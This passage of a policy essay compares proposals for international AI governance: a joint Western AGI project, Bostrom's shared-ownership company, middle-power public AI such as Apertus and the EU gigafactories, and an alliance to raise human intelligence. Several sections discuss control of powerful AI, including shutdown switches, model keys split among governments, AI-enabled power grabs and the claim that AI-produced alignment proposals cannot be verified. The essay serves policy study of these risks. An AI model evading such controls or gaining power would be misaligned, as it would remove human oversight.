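A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it didn't attack members or train models above the limit without permission. It could buy cheap but restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and it would receive part of the 10% of the project set aside for such countries. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among them and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.026% of the project from the equal half. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that broke the rules.

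These terms are harsher than Intelsat's. The 1964 treaty, *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (Philippine Supreme Court E-Library), cites a United Nations principle that satellite communications should be available to nations on a "global and non-discriminatory basis". Forethought's proposal deliberately discriminates against outsiders because it needs them to stop training frontier models, and it has to penalize those that continue.

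This matters most for China. Forethought assumes that the United States would reject China as a founder but encourage it to join later. China would gain profits, some votes and the right to buy advanced chips. In return, it would have to stop training frontier AI independently. Even if it bought the entire 23% on offer, the nine founders would still have enough votes to overrule it on everything.

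An excluded China might race harder or try to sabotage the project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers whether concentrating American development might provoke China to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause, even with a large lead, and that would defeat its main purpose.

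Forethought replies that outsiders who share in the benefits have less reason to steal models or start a conflict. This is plausible for a country that could never have competed, but less so for China, which would be trading its own frontier programme for a minority stake and a promise about sovereignty. The draft treaty gives non-members no way to enforce that promise.

### The objection from concentrated power

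Even a project that satisfied China might be dangerous. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, warns against a single project reaching AGI first and using it to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. It concedes that a single project may still be the best option, since separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes the worry further, arguing that the project's governing board could become, in effect, an unelected world government. Whoever builds AGI must decide whose instructions it follows, and by default it would follow the board's. If the AI then improved itself fast enough, the project could become far stronger than everyone else.

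Forethought argues for putting several democratic governments in charge, because if one turned authoritarian the others could resist it. Company boards, by contrast, have never had to govern political power. Forethought would also fix each country's voting weight in advance, so that no country could later gain votes by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps digital ones. The founding terms would be temporary, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

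The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its models and split the keys so that using the models would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought adds "if technically feasible", an important condition because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt a model to run it. Shutting down the data centres would not disable a copy that someone had already moved elsewhere. Forethought also suspects that the United States might refuse the switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

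This is a good answer to someone who otherwise expects a purely American government project, but it is less convincing to someone who would prefer several regulated companies. Forethought, which has made the most detailed case for a single project, has doubts itself. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralising development would be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought's support for a joint project is also tentative. In a note to the proposal, its author reports growing hesitation, because rapid self-improvement now seems somewhat less likely and ordinary commercial incentives seem more likely to make AI safe. Forethought does not currently plan to continue this research.

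### Slow committees and leaked secrets

International bodies are often slow, and Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of its plan. A slow project could fall behind its competitors or make poor decisions in an emergency. To avoid this, the plan would let the American majority settle daily business and leave the engineering to companies. Forethought also cites Intelsat, which went from an act of Congress to a signed agreement in two years because the United States negotiated with a few allies, left out the United Nations and postponed the hardest questions.

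Two years was quick for a treaty, but AI could advance a great deal in that time. If open-weight models stayed only about four months behind closed ones, anyone could download a model as good as today's best long before the members signed. The project would then have to start from nothing and overtake everyone else, or persuade its members to police a technology that had already spread.

More partners also mean more people who could leak or steal a model. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multinational project might find it hard or impossible to stop its technology spreading, and that this alone could make it a bad idea. Forethought would give full technical access only to a small group of founders. It suggested in its 2025 study that a project limited to the Five Eyes, whose governments already share secrets, would have the fewest problems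 with trust. The 2026 proposal adds four countries from outside that alliance because the project needs their chips. Including them makes the plan more attractive to the United States because it helps with supply, but it also makes the technology harder to protect.

A single project wouldn't clearly be more secure. It could spend more on security than several smaller projects, but Forethought notes that it might also provoke larger and earlier attacks.

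### Shares instead of a treaty

Bostrom's alternative requires much less of governments. One or more companies would continue building AI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. He regards the present arrangement as a rough version of this model, and he wrote partly to argue against moving away from it, especially through nationalisation.

In the fullest version, a single American company would lead. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The United States would still regulate the company and could block an unsafe product or halt development. But it would promise not to seize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make that promise believable, the company could put data centres abroad, and foreign governments could hold keys that would let a large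 enough group of them shut down the American ones. Bostrom relies most on the self-interest of politicians and rich investors, who would have a reason to oppose confiscation if they owned shares.

Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned equally by them and by nobody else would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. (The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything.) He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The difference is small, and the comparison is with a project owned by one country rather than several.

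Owning a share of the profits also doesn't guarantee much say in how the company is run. In Bostrom's example, the most widely available shares carry one vote each, while a special class, which might go to founders, carries a thousand votes per share. If 1% of the shares belonged to that class, its holders would have 1% of the profits and 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be spread widely too. The objection about concentrated power still applies, and Forethought fears that the chief executive of such a company could outwit or ignore the board. Bostrom answers that the company and the government would limit each other.

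The model's main attraction is that it is feasible. It uses existing company law, needs little or no public money and would suit the people who already run and own AI companies. Bostrom doubts that the United States, China and other leading states would now close their own programmes in favour of a joint one. If they ever became willing to, he suggests, they might also be willing to leave development to an American company and buy shares in it. He grants that they might still prefer a joint project, because one run by governments could seem more legitimate and its profits could escape American tax. He also concedes that the chance to invest is not currently enough to make America's rivals give up their own efforts to build AGI.

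## Public AI built by middle powers

Forethought's joint project and Bostrom's company both depend on the United States, and MAGIC would also need China's agreement. Some supporters of public AI think middle powers can build AI together now, without either country's agreement, by pooling what they already have. They think each would do better that way than by renting AI from American or Chinese companies. In October 2025, Jacob Taylor of the Brookings Institution and Joshua Tan of the nonprofit Metagov argued in the Taipei Times that countries should start by sharing infrastructure instead of negotiating intricate treaties. On this view, countries need not wait for a crisis, for the United Nations forums or for China's AI cooperation organisation.

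Free-riding is a problem for this plan because Taylor and Tan want the group to give its basic models away. They point out that national laboratories and companies now pay separately for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. If the laboratories and companies shared that stage, they could spend up to 70% of the money on specialised models and distribution instead. But a free-rider would save the same money, so members would need another reason to pay, such as contracts for their own companies or a say in what the models learn.

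A public AI project built by middle powers would not stop anyone else from building frontier AI. If it succeeded, it would add a competitor to the race, though its members would control it.

### The blueprint for a partnership

The blueprint for middle powers, published in November 2025, has 29 authors, including researchers at Oxford, the Mila institute in Montreal, RWTH Aachen and KAIST, a South Korean science university. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without its own frontier AI must choose between dependency and weakness. If it buys foreign AI, the supplier's government can cut off the service, copy sensitive data or demand worse terms of trade. If it avoids foreign AI, its economy and armed forces fall behind.

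They don't think open-weight models solve the problem. A licence may forbid military use, as Meta's did for its Llama models, and governments may stop companies from releasing models that could help someone build weapons.

The blueprint names no founding members, total budget or starting date, although its authors warn that the opportunity is closing. KAIST (2026) presented it in January and gave South Korea, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany and Singapore as examples of countries that might take part.

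The argument for pooling is strongest for computing power. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries that share one training run can each pay a tenth. Running the model costs more with every user, but each member can pay for its own users. Members could also split the high cost of having experts label data, which companies now do in private.

The argument about researchers is weaker. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and hope many would "call home". But a researcher who left France for California twenty years ago counts towards the 87, and the partnership would have to persuade them to move.

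They project the cost of staying at the frontier as follows.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures are extrapolated from past growth rates, and each is the price of a single training run or cluster rather than a year's budget. The training costs also exclude salaries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had predicted that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times the blueprint's figure for that year.

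The blueprint does not count on middle powers matching American spending. It cites DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the best models for less money, and proposes betting on new algorithms and on reliability, which hospitals and banks may value more than raw ability. The partnership would have a few central sites, fewer than there are members, and appointed managers who could act without waiting for every government to agree. The blueprint argues that even if the partnership never reached the frontier, its members would still have the researchers, datasets and computing centres they had paid for.

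### A company instead of a laboratory

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more commercial approach, in which ten countries and other middle powers would merge their existing efforts into a "Public AI Company". The ten are Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Each would put forward a company or a public laboratory, such as Mistral, Canada's Cohere or the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

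The partners would pretrain models together and sell access through one service. Each would then adapt the models to its own language and culture and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines bought Airbus planes and flew them under their own names.

They complain that hardly anyone uses the public AI built so far. Governments pay laboratories to build models, but the laboratories are good at research and have little money or skill for turning a model into a product. Private national champions also struggle. In mid-2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, while ChatGPT had about 80% worldwide.

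The company would therefore look for customers before trying to build a frontier model, which Tan and colleagues estimate would cost $2 billion. They think ten people from two laboratories could produce a first version in three months, using existing open models and about $150,000 of computing. That work wouldn't need approval from senior politicians. Later, governments could buy shares, promise to use the models in public services or regulate the national partners as utilities. The economist Diane Coyle, a co-author, makes the same case in Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* and calls the plan technically and financially viable.

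A $150,000 pilot could show whether people want the service, but it wouldn't show whether ten governments would pay for a $2 billion model.

### How CERN and Airbus began

KAIST compares the blueprint's partnership to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it came into force the following year. They built one laboratory near Geneva and paid for it in proportion to national income. Abecassis and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which members could contribute computing, data or staff as well as money, and would get access in proportion to their contributions.

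CERN is a good example of countries paying for a large facility on another country's territory. However, it publishes its results and does not sell a product. Tan and colleagues admire its open governance but think a "CERN for AI" would have the wrong incentives for making a product and too little access to capital.

By the late 1960s, several European aircraft manufacturers were each too small to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to develop an airliner together, but Britain withdrew in 1969. The other two set up Airbus in 1970, while a British company continued to make the wings. Spain joined soon afterwards, and Britain came back in 1979. Governments lent much of the development money, to be repaid out of sales, and also promised to buy aircraft. Airbus began with only two committed governments, which supports the idea that a few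 willing countries can start a joint project without the rest.

AI is a harder business for governments to enter this way. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that airliners had only a few buyers, many of them national airlines, so governments could guarantee demand. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, and they can switch to another service in minutes. An airliner design also sells for decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. Airbus could survive slow early sales of its first plane, the A300, because the plane was not out of date when sales picked up.

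### Apertus and the Public AI Inference Utility

The best working example of public AI comes from a single country, Switzerland. In September 2025 the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose data, code and weights are all open. It has two versions, one with 70 billion weights, or parameters, and one with 8 billion. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, report that the team used 4,096 Nvidia chips to train the larger version on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. About 20 researchers worked on it substantially for six months, and some 80 others helped.

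Sanders and Schneier estimate that the computing would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. The resulting Swiss model, Apertus, was roughly as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in 2022. Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored above 92%.

Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, handles images and audio and can reason in several steps, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Version 2.0, now in training and due in early 2027, will be the largest model the Swiss can train on their own machines.

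Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counted more than four million downloads in the first year and found that Apertus had real uses but also weaknesses on important tasks. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer may download a model many times and another may serve thousands of people from one copy. The number of providers offering Apertus, now more than ten, may be a better sign. One of them, the Swiss company Proton, lets users share their chats with the Apertus researchers, who otherwise lack the everyday feedback that large AI companies collect.

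The international part of the project is the Public AI Inference Utility, a website where anyone can use Apertus and other public models. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) Metagov operates it with money from Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute, among others, and Tan leads its product work. Its computing power comes from donors including the Swiss supercomputing centre, national programmes in Australia, Germany and Singapore, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. It required no treaty, so Taylor and Tan cite it as evidence that their approach works.

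The project works on a very small scale. Public AI reported more than 15,000 users in its first week. Two months later, its minutes, *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), listed 1,534 active users but described the number as not very reliable. By June 2026 the service had thousands of daily users, according to AWS (2026). The partners have donated spare capacity to run a finished model that Switzerland paid for, but they haven't yet jointly paid to train one.

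Singapore may be moving towards that kind of sharing. It trained the first versions of its SEA-LION model from scratch, then began adapting models from Google and Alibaba because that gave better results for the money. Sanders and Schneier report that an upcoming version will build on Apertus.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union has the largest joint computing programme among middle powers. On 30 July 2026 its supercomputing body, EuroHPC, invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Each would have 100,000 advanced chips or more and be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre in the EU (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*). The plan calls for €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors.

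Industry-led consortia would build and run the sites. Governments would promise to buy computing time, making them what EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) calls an "anchor customer". Researchers, companies and public bodies would use the computing time for their own purposes, so the programme would supply computing for many models rather than produce a shared one.

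Governments have found less than half of the public money. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that only €1 billion of the €5 billion due from the EU is available now, and that the rest depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that politicians have not agreed on. National governments have pledged about €3 billion. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reported that 18 of the 27 member states had promised a contribution. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for the commitment.

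Bidders have also been slow to apply. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels moved the original deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. EuroHPC JU then gave bidders for the smaller sites until 4 February 2027, explaining in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that governments needed time to finish their budget procedures. Bidders for the larger sites have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

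EuroHPC expects to choose the winning gigafactory sites in early 2027 and wants them running within 18 months, so the first may not open until the second half of 2028. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five gigafactories by 2027 when they argued that middle powers would have enough computing power.

### Does the money match the frontier?

Public AI projects have far less money than frontier companies. Based on the blueprint's figure and Sanders and Schneier's, a leading training run in 2025 cost five to fourteen times as much as all the computing for Apertus. Frontier companies also pay for many experiments and several large runs a year. The €30 billion that Europe hopes to raise over several years is roughly a twentieth of what the largest American technology companies will spend on computing in 2026 alone.

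If all seven gigafactories open with 100,000 chips each, and each chip is equivalent to two and a half H100s, together they would have the equivalent of 1.75 million H100s. That is about what OpenAI alone had access to at the end of 2025. The gigafactories would reach that level at least two and a half years later, and would have to share their chips among the researchers and businesses of a whole continent.

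Even this is optimistic, because much of the capacity belongs to a second phase. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the EU would contribute up to €200 million to each larger site in the first phase and up to €800 million in the second, which depends on future budgets. Fakti.bg adds that public money covers only the AI chips, leaving investors to pay for buildings, networks, staff and electricity. Some potential bidders doubt that enough European companies want to train their own models. A joint laboratory could provide some of that demand, and Tan and colleagues argue that their company would fill gaps in the gigafactory programme.

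They also reply that shared AI can be useful without being at the frontier. A town hall that wants to summarise letters or answer questions about permits may care more about price, privacy and local languages than about having the best reasoning. Sanders and Schneier cite an analysis of chatbot comparisons in which people preferred the model with a much higher knowledge score only 67% of the time. They infer that someone who gave the same task to Apertus and GPT-5 might prefer Apertus's answer about a third of the time. That seems plausible for a short conversation, but much less so for long tasks such as writing software, where an early mistake can ruin the rest.

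A public model also has to compete with free ones from companies. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, well ahead of Apertus. But Apertus's developers publish their training data, so a government can inspect the model in ways that it can't inspect one from Alibaba or Meta. They also removed more than 2.5 million documents from the data because the website owners had objected to AI training.

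This is a good defence of Apertus and of a modest Public AI Company, but not of the blueprint, which argues that members will escape dependency and weakness only if they develop "frontier-competitive capabilities". If that is right, a cheap and useful model would improve public services but leave members dependent and weak.

### Who gets the sites and contracts?

Governments like to spend AI money at home. Antena 3 reports that EU rules require each government to commit to buying computing from its own national project, in an amount that at least matches the EU's contribution. A country without a bid therefore has little reason to pay. EuroHPC expects the seven sites to be in at least seven countries. This makes the plan easier to agree on but spreads out the chips, and a single large training run works better when they are close together.

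Countries are already competing publicly for AI gigafactories. Spain's minister for digital transformation, Óscar López, said in August that he was "absolutely convinced" the Spanish bid would be among the first winners, according to Europa Press' *López confía en que España acoja una de las tres primeras gigafactorías* (2026). Germany also wants at least one site, but German companies are hesitating. Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*, citing Handelsblatt, reported in early December that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left a planned bid led by the builder Hochtief. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom is wary of the economics.

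The same article describes a more encouraging bid by Telia, Nokia and three other companies to build one gigafactory with jointly run sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Some countries may therefore find it easier to cooperate in a small regional group than across the whole EU.

Tan and colleagues know that national rivalry could ruin their company. They cite Gaia-X, a European cloud project that suffered from infighting, and recommend starting with four laboratories instead of twenty, with no permanent national quotas. They would also set milestones and close the company if it failed. These precautions are sensible, but Airbus itself gave France the final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. That division helped keep governments committed, and a company without quotas would need another way to do so.

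### American chips

Every large project described here depends on American hardware. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, and AWS provides some of the computing for the Public AI Inference Utility. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that computing power in practice means American chips, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. For the gigafactories, the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to follow up on the EU's trade deal with the United States, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

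Washington can therefore hinder a middle-power project even if it was never asked to join. In June 2026 American export controls led Anthropic to block access to Claude. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, argues that Switzerland needs its own model because access to foreign AI isn't guaranteed, and Blick gives the block as the leading example. The block supports Schlag's case, but it also shows that the American government will use export controls on AI, and it could use them on chips.

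A chip ban would act more slowly than a ban on a model. Anthropic can cut off a foreign customer immediately, but chips that a country has already installed would normally keep working, and nobody can recall the published weights of Apertus. The partnership could keep using the chips and models it had without American consent while its members looked for other suppliers or threatened to withhold the Dutch machines that chipmakers need. Abecassis and colleagues also suggest investing in chipmaking at home, and they hope that advanced AI would speed up that work. But new factories take years to build, and a project trying to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new chips, so for now middle powers can't keep up with OpenAI without American consent.

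## The case for an alliance to raise human intelligence

An alliance to raise human intelligence would invest in people, so it would not have to buy new chips every year to keep up with OpenAI. But it would need Washington and Beijing to halt the race for superintelligence while the research went on, which would be harder to get than money for chips. The argument for the alliance has six steps.

1. Nobody can yet build superintelligence safely.
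2. The research needed to make it safe may be beyond anyone now alive.
3. Biotechnology could make people more able.
4. A pause on AI without more able people has no planned end.
5. A country that raised intelligence alone would alarm the others.
6. States should therefore do it together.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the first steps of the case, and most of the rest comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who writes online as tsvibt. Neither source argues at length that states should act together. Readers have to assemble that argument from remarks about what could go wrong if states didn't.

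### Why today's researchers may not be enough

*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), briefly describes the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the institute. It starts from the claim that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Many people disagree and expect developers to keep such systems under control, perhaps by giving up some performance. Experiments on today's models can't settle the question because the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. A government that finds both views plausible may decide that it can't risk letting a rival build superhuman AI first.

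Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers with alchemists, who were often sure they had learned how to turn lead into gold. The alchemists lacked the right chemistry and couldn't tell a real discovery from an exciting mistake. In most sciences, researchers survive such mistakes and learn from them, but a failed attempt at superintelligence might leave nobody to learn. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the book's website, calls alignment "far beyond what today's researchers can solve on the first critical try".

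They hope that people slightly smarter than Einstein would catch themselves rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They chose Einstein as their example because he worked out general relativity from a few hints in the evidence, long before clocks on satellites showed its effects.

An alternative is to have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody has correct answers to train such an AI on, or a way to check whether its proposals are safe. Augmented researchers' proposals would also be difficult to check, since a government would be relying on people much cleverer than its own experts. Yudkowsky and Soares think the government would have more reason to trust these researchers than an AI, because humans come "pre-aligned", with the same kind of brain and the same basic emotions as everyone else. They still take the risk of a power grab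 seriously, and would want the researchers to be visibly altruistic from the start, to gain intelligence slowly and to work in an institution with good incentives.

### Would smarter people make AI safer?

*HIA and X-risk part 2* (tsvibt, 2026) describes strong augmentation as a gain of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius. Yudkowsky and Soares report that biotechnology researchers see promising approaches, but add that "it remains very uncertain whether a plan like this would realistically pan out". Even a successful plan might not reduce the risk from AI.

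The quickest argument that raising human intelligence would make the world safer is the reversal test, which tsvibt takes from Bostrom. The world would presumably not be safer if everyone were less intelligent. It would be an odd coincidence if people today had exactly the safest level of intelligence, so a higher level would probably be safer. The sequel replies that laws, institutions and social pressure have adapted to people as they are, and a fast change could weaken them. If so, there is a reason for the present level to be the safest, at least for a while.

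tsvibt also argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. For example, piling up nuclear material until it melts down is much easier than running a power station. Extra brainpower should therefore help people trying to make AI safe more than it helps people who are careless with it.

The sequel also gives reasons to doubt this. Researchers who want to make AI more capable can run many experiments, see what works and combine it with other people's ideas, so thousands of fairly clever people can make progress at once. Alignment researchers have few useful experiments to run, because the most important problems may appear only in systems nobody has built. They also need patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure. A modest rise in intelligence might therefore mostly speed up the dangerous research, and only people of extraordinary ability would do much for alignment.

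Augmentation could also make AI research harder to police. Governments can find a large training run because it needs a huge data centre, but they can't easily find a theorist with an ordinary computer and a new idea. The sequel guesses that augmentation would speed up theoretical work more than large training runs, because theory depends more on difficult ideas. If so, an alliance that also limits AI would be helping the research its inspectors were least able to see.

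tsvibt hopes that cleverer AI researchers would recognise the danger and stop, and that their colleagues would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who plainly understood AI better. A reader of the sequel objected that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risk from AI. This is suggestive evidence, but people choose careers for many reasons, and a field as small as alignment could hardly have employed millions. If good strategic judgement has little to do with IQ, augmentation could create new problems faster than it solved old ones.

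### A pause with no way out

An agreement between governments to stop the development of superintelligence would have to hold year after year while chips improved and researchers found ways to do more with less computing. *New cause area* (tsvibt, 2026) treats a pause as the top priority, but tsvibt had already warned in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that delay "only helps if you have an out".

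Augmentation might produce researchers who could solve alignment, after which it would be safe to end the pause. It might also make the pause easier to bear, if millions of very gifted people were already supplying the cures, inventions and cheap goods that people hope to get from AI.

But the conditions for ending a pause need not include augmentation. *The perpetual technological cage* reproduces a widely signed statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. His objection suggests that governments would have to approve one institution to build it, and that this institution would look a lot like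 MAGIC.

The statement therefore sets conditions for ending a pause but includes no plan for meeting them. Augmentation is one possible plan. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it the most promising they know of, but they want governments to invest in several others.

### Should states do it together?

If one country raised its people's intelligence and kept the method to itself, other governments might hurry to build advanced AI "in a bid to not be overtaken", as tsvibt writes in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. The augmentation programme would then speed up the AI race it was meant to end. Disputes over augmentation could also distract governments from agreeing on AI.

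A programme to alter children's genes would frighten rivals less than a secret AI project, because the children would need about two decades to become researchers and rivals would have time to respond. But sharing the method might not remove the fear. In the discussion under *New cause area*, a critic called titotal imagines that Bulgaria adopts genetic augmentation while Romania bans it, and predicts that Bulgarians would treat Romanians as inferiors. An alliance could offer the technology to both countries, but one might still refuse it. tsvibt replies to titotal that augmented children would vary too much to form a distinct group, and that the technology should be cheap and available to everyone.

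Some supporters of an AI ban think all factions could accept intelligence augmentation, including those that would never trust one another with a superintelligence. They think rival governments could never agree on whose values a superintelligence should serve, because whoever controlled it might settle every dispute at once. Augmentation would be gradual, so states could keep negotiating as it progressed. This seems too optimistic, because many people oppose augmentation for moral reasons unrelated to the balance of power.

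David Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, comes closest in this literature to proposing an alliance. He compares the proposed agreement on AI to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have sometimes formed against an urgent common threat. But that coalition would aim to prevent superintelligence, which its members could do without raising anyone's intelligence.

"Plan B for strong AI", a draft chapter from the historian Michael Bess's *Wisdom at the Brink* (2018), describes shared ownership of AI but no alliance to augment human intelligence. In one of its fictional scenes, all of humanity owns a network of intelligent machines under United Nations trusteeship. Enhancement in that world is left to families, and a married couple argue at dinner about which enhancements to choose for themselves and their son.

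Yudkowsky and Soares recommend keeping augmentation separate from limits on AI. They tell people who dislike augmentation that "we can still shake hands with you on shutting down frontier AI development", and they would postpone the argument over whether governments should subsidise augmentation or ban it. This is sensible advice, and it counts against an alliance, because a treaty covering both issues would give every government that objected to genetic engineering a reason to reject the limits on AI. tsvibt also wants a liberal and diverse democracy to develop augmentation technology first, which is hard to reconcile with an equal partnership between the United States and China.

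Two separate agreements look more practical. All the states able to build frontier AI could join a slowdown agreement, and a smaller number could run an augmentation programme. The smaller group would still have to share its results with outsiders to avoid alarming them.

### Better tools instead of better brains

In a milder version of the proposal, governments would steer AI towards tools that help people and away from systems that replace them, without altering brains or embryos. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the views of several people who support both aims. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases, but no autonomous machines smarter than people. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also wants AI tools for medicine and national security, and doubts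 that most people want AI to imitate humans.

In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Qureshi is more interested in tools that improve judgement and coordination. AGI might compress a century of progress into a decade, which would leave governments with more serious decisions to make and less time to make them. Qureshi therefore wants developers to build these tools and get them into wide use quickly.

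This version draws wider support because it requires less. Parents don't have to make irreversible choices for their children, sick people could benefit soon, and companies could keep selling many of their current products. Supporters can also describe the limits in modest terms. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the statement only requires adequate safety measures and isn't a ban in the usual sense.

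Critics think competition would gradually undo any arrangement in which AI advises and people decide. For example, two insurance companies might both use AI to advise the staff who decide claims. If one lets the AI decide simple claims, which is faster and cheaper, the other has to follow or lose customers. The next year they do the same with harder claims. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* describes this kind of erosion, in which people hand over control through steps that each make sense locally, and no group is strong enough to stop the process. A government could require human decisions by law, but its companies would then compete with foreign ones that had no such rule, and armies would face the same pressure.

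Competition may be easier to restrain than this suggests. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI is a huge risk while apparently giving in to the race, and asks why the four couldn't simply agree to do something about it. Such an agreement would help with superintelligence, but it would do much less about the insurers, because thousands of companies in every industry decide how far to rely on AI.

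Better tools also wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that alignment is beyond present researchers. In tsvibt's *Overview*, the entry for large language models as a method of strong augmentation is one word, "no". The survey accepts that inventions such as the printing press and the search engine have helped people think, but tsvibt doubts that such aids can do enough, because nobody understands the underlying process of thought well enough to improve it reliably.

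### What an alliance would have to do

An alliance would first have to fund research that companies have little reason to pay for. Much of it is basic science, such as how egg and sperm cells develop, and competitors could use the results once they were published. *SFF's HSEE grant round* (tsvibt, 2026) recommends looking for neglected work that would complete technologies that larger fields are already developing. The alliance would also need to fund work on ethics and regulation. tsvibt argues that a project that ignored the public's concerns would deservedly lose the talent, money and legal freedom it needed.

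Members would also have to share their data. Genetic predictions tend to work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied, so a method based mainly on European data could benefit European families more, even if every country had the right to use it.

Access is the hardest part to design. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that everyone could use the technology, since restricting it would be unfair, cause conflict and probably not work for long. Wide access would also help the majority who oppose dangerous AI keep up with the few who might build it. But it would weaken the incentive to join the alliance, and the usual remedy, excluding non-members, could frighten them into building AI faster.

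Universal access also conflicts with the idea of an altruistic research team. Yudkowsky and Soares can imagine an institution choosing kind and careful adults before augmenting them. But if the method works only on embryos, nobody can know what the children will be like. tsvibt also explicitly rules out defending augmentation by arguing that only good people would get it.

The alliance would need safety and consent rules suited to each method, because an adult can weigh the risks of a brain implant but an embryo can't consent. The *Overview* replies that parents could also choose genes that made the child exceptionally healthy and sane. That might make the decision kinder, but the child still wouldn't have made it. Regulators would have to follow the children for many years and stop clinics from selling treatments that didn't work.

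Finally, members would have to promise not to force anyone to have children, choose particular traits or undergo treatment. The promise would be hard to monitor inside a dictatorship, and titotal objects that whoever develops the technology won't control how governments use it. The promise would also have to protect augmented people after they grew up. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that a regime willing to force augmentation on people might also force them to work on AGI. If members kept the promise, the children would be free to become musicians or surgeons, or to take well-paid jobs making AI more capable, and governments that had paid for the programme to solve alignment would have no right to their help.

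### The money so far

Philanthropists have begun to fund augmentation, though on a tiny scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment" one of its three special themes for 2026, alongside climate change and animal welfare. It planned to give $2 million to $4 million in this round, according to tsvibt, and set a deadline of July 8. Recommendations were expected in autumn 2026, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities.

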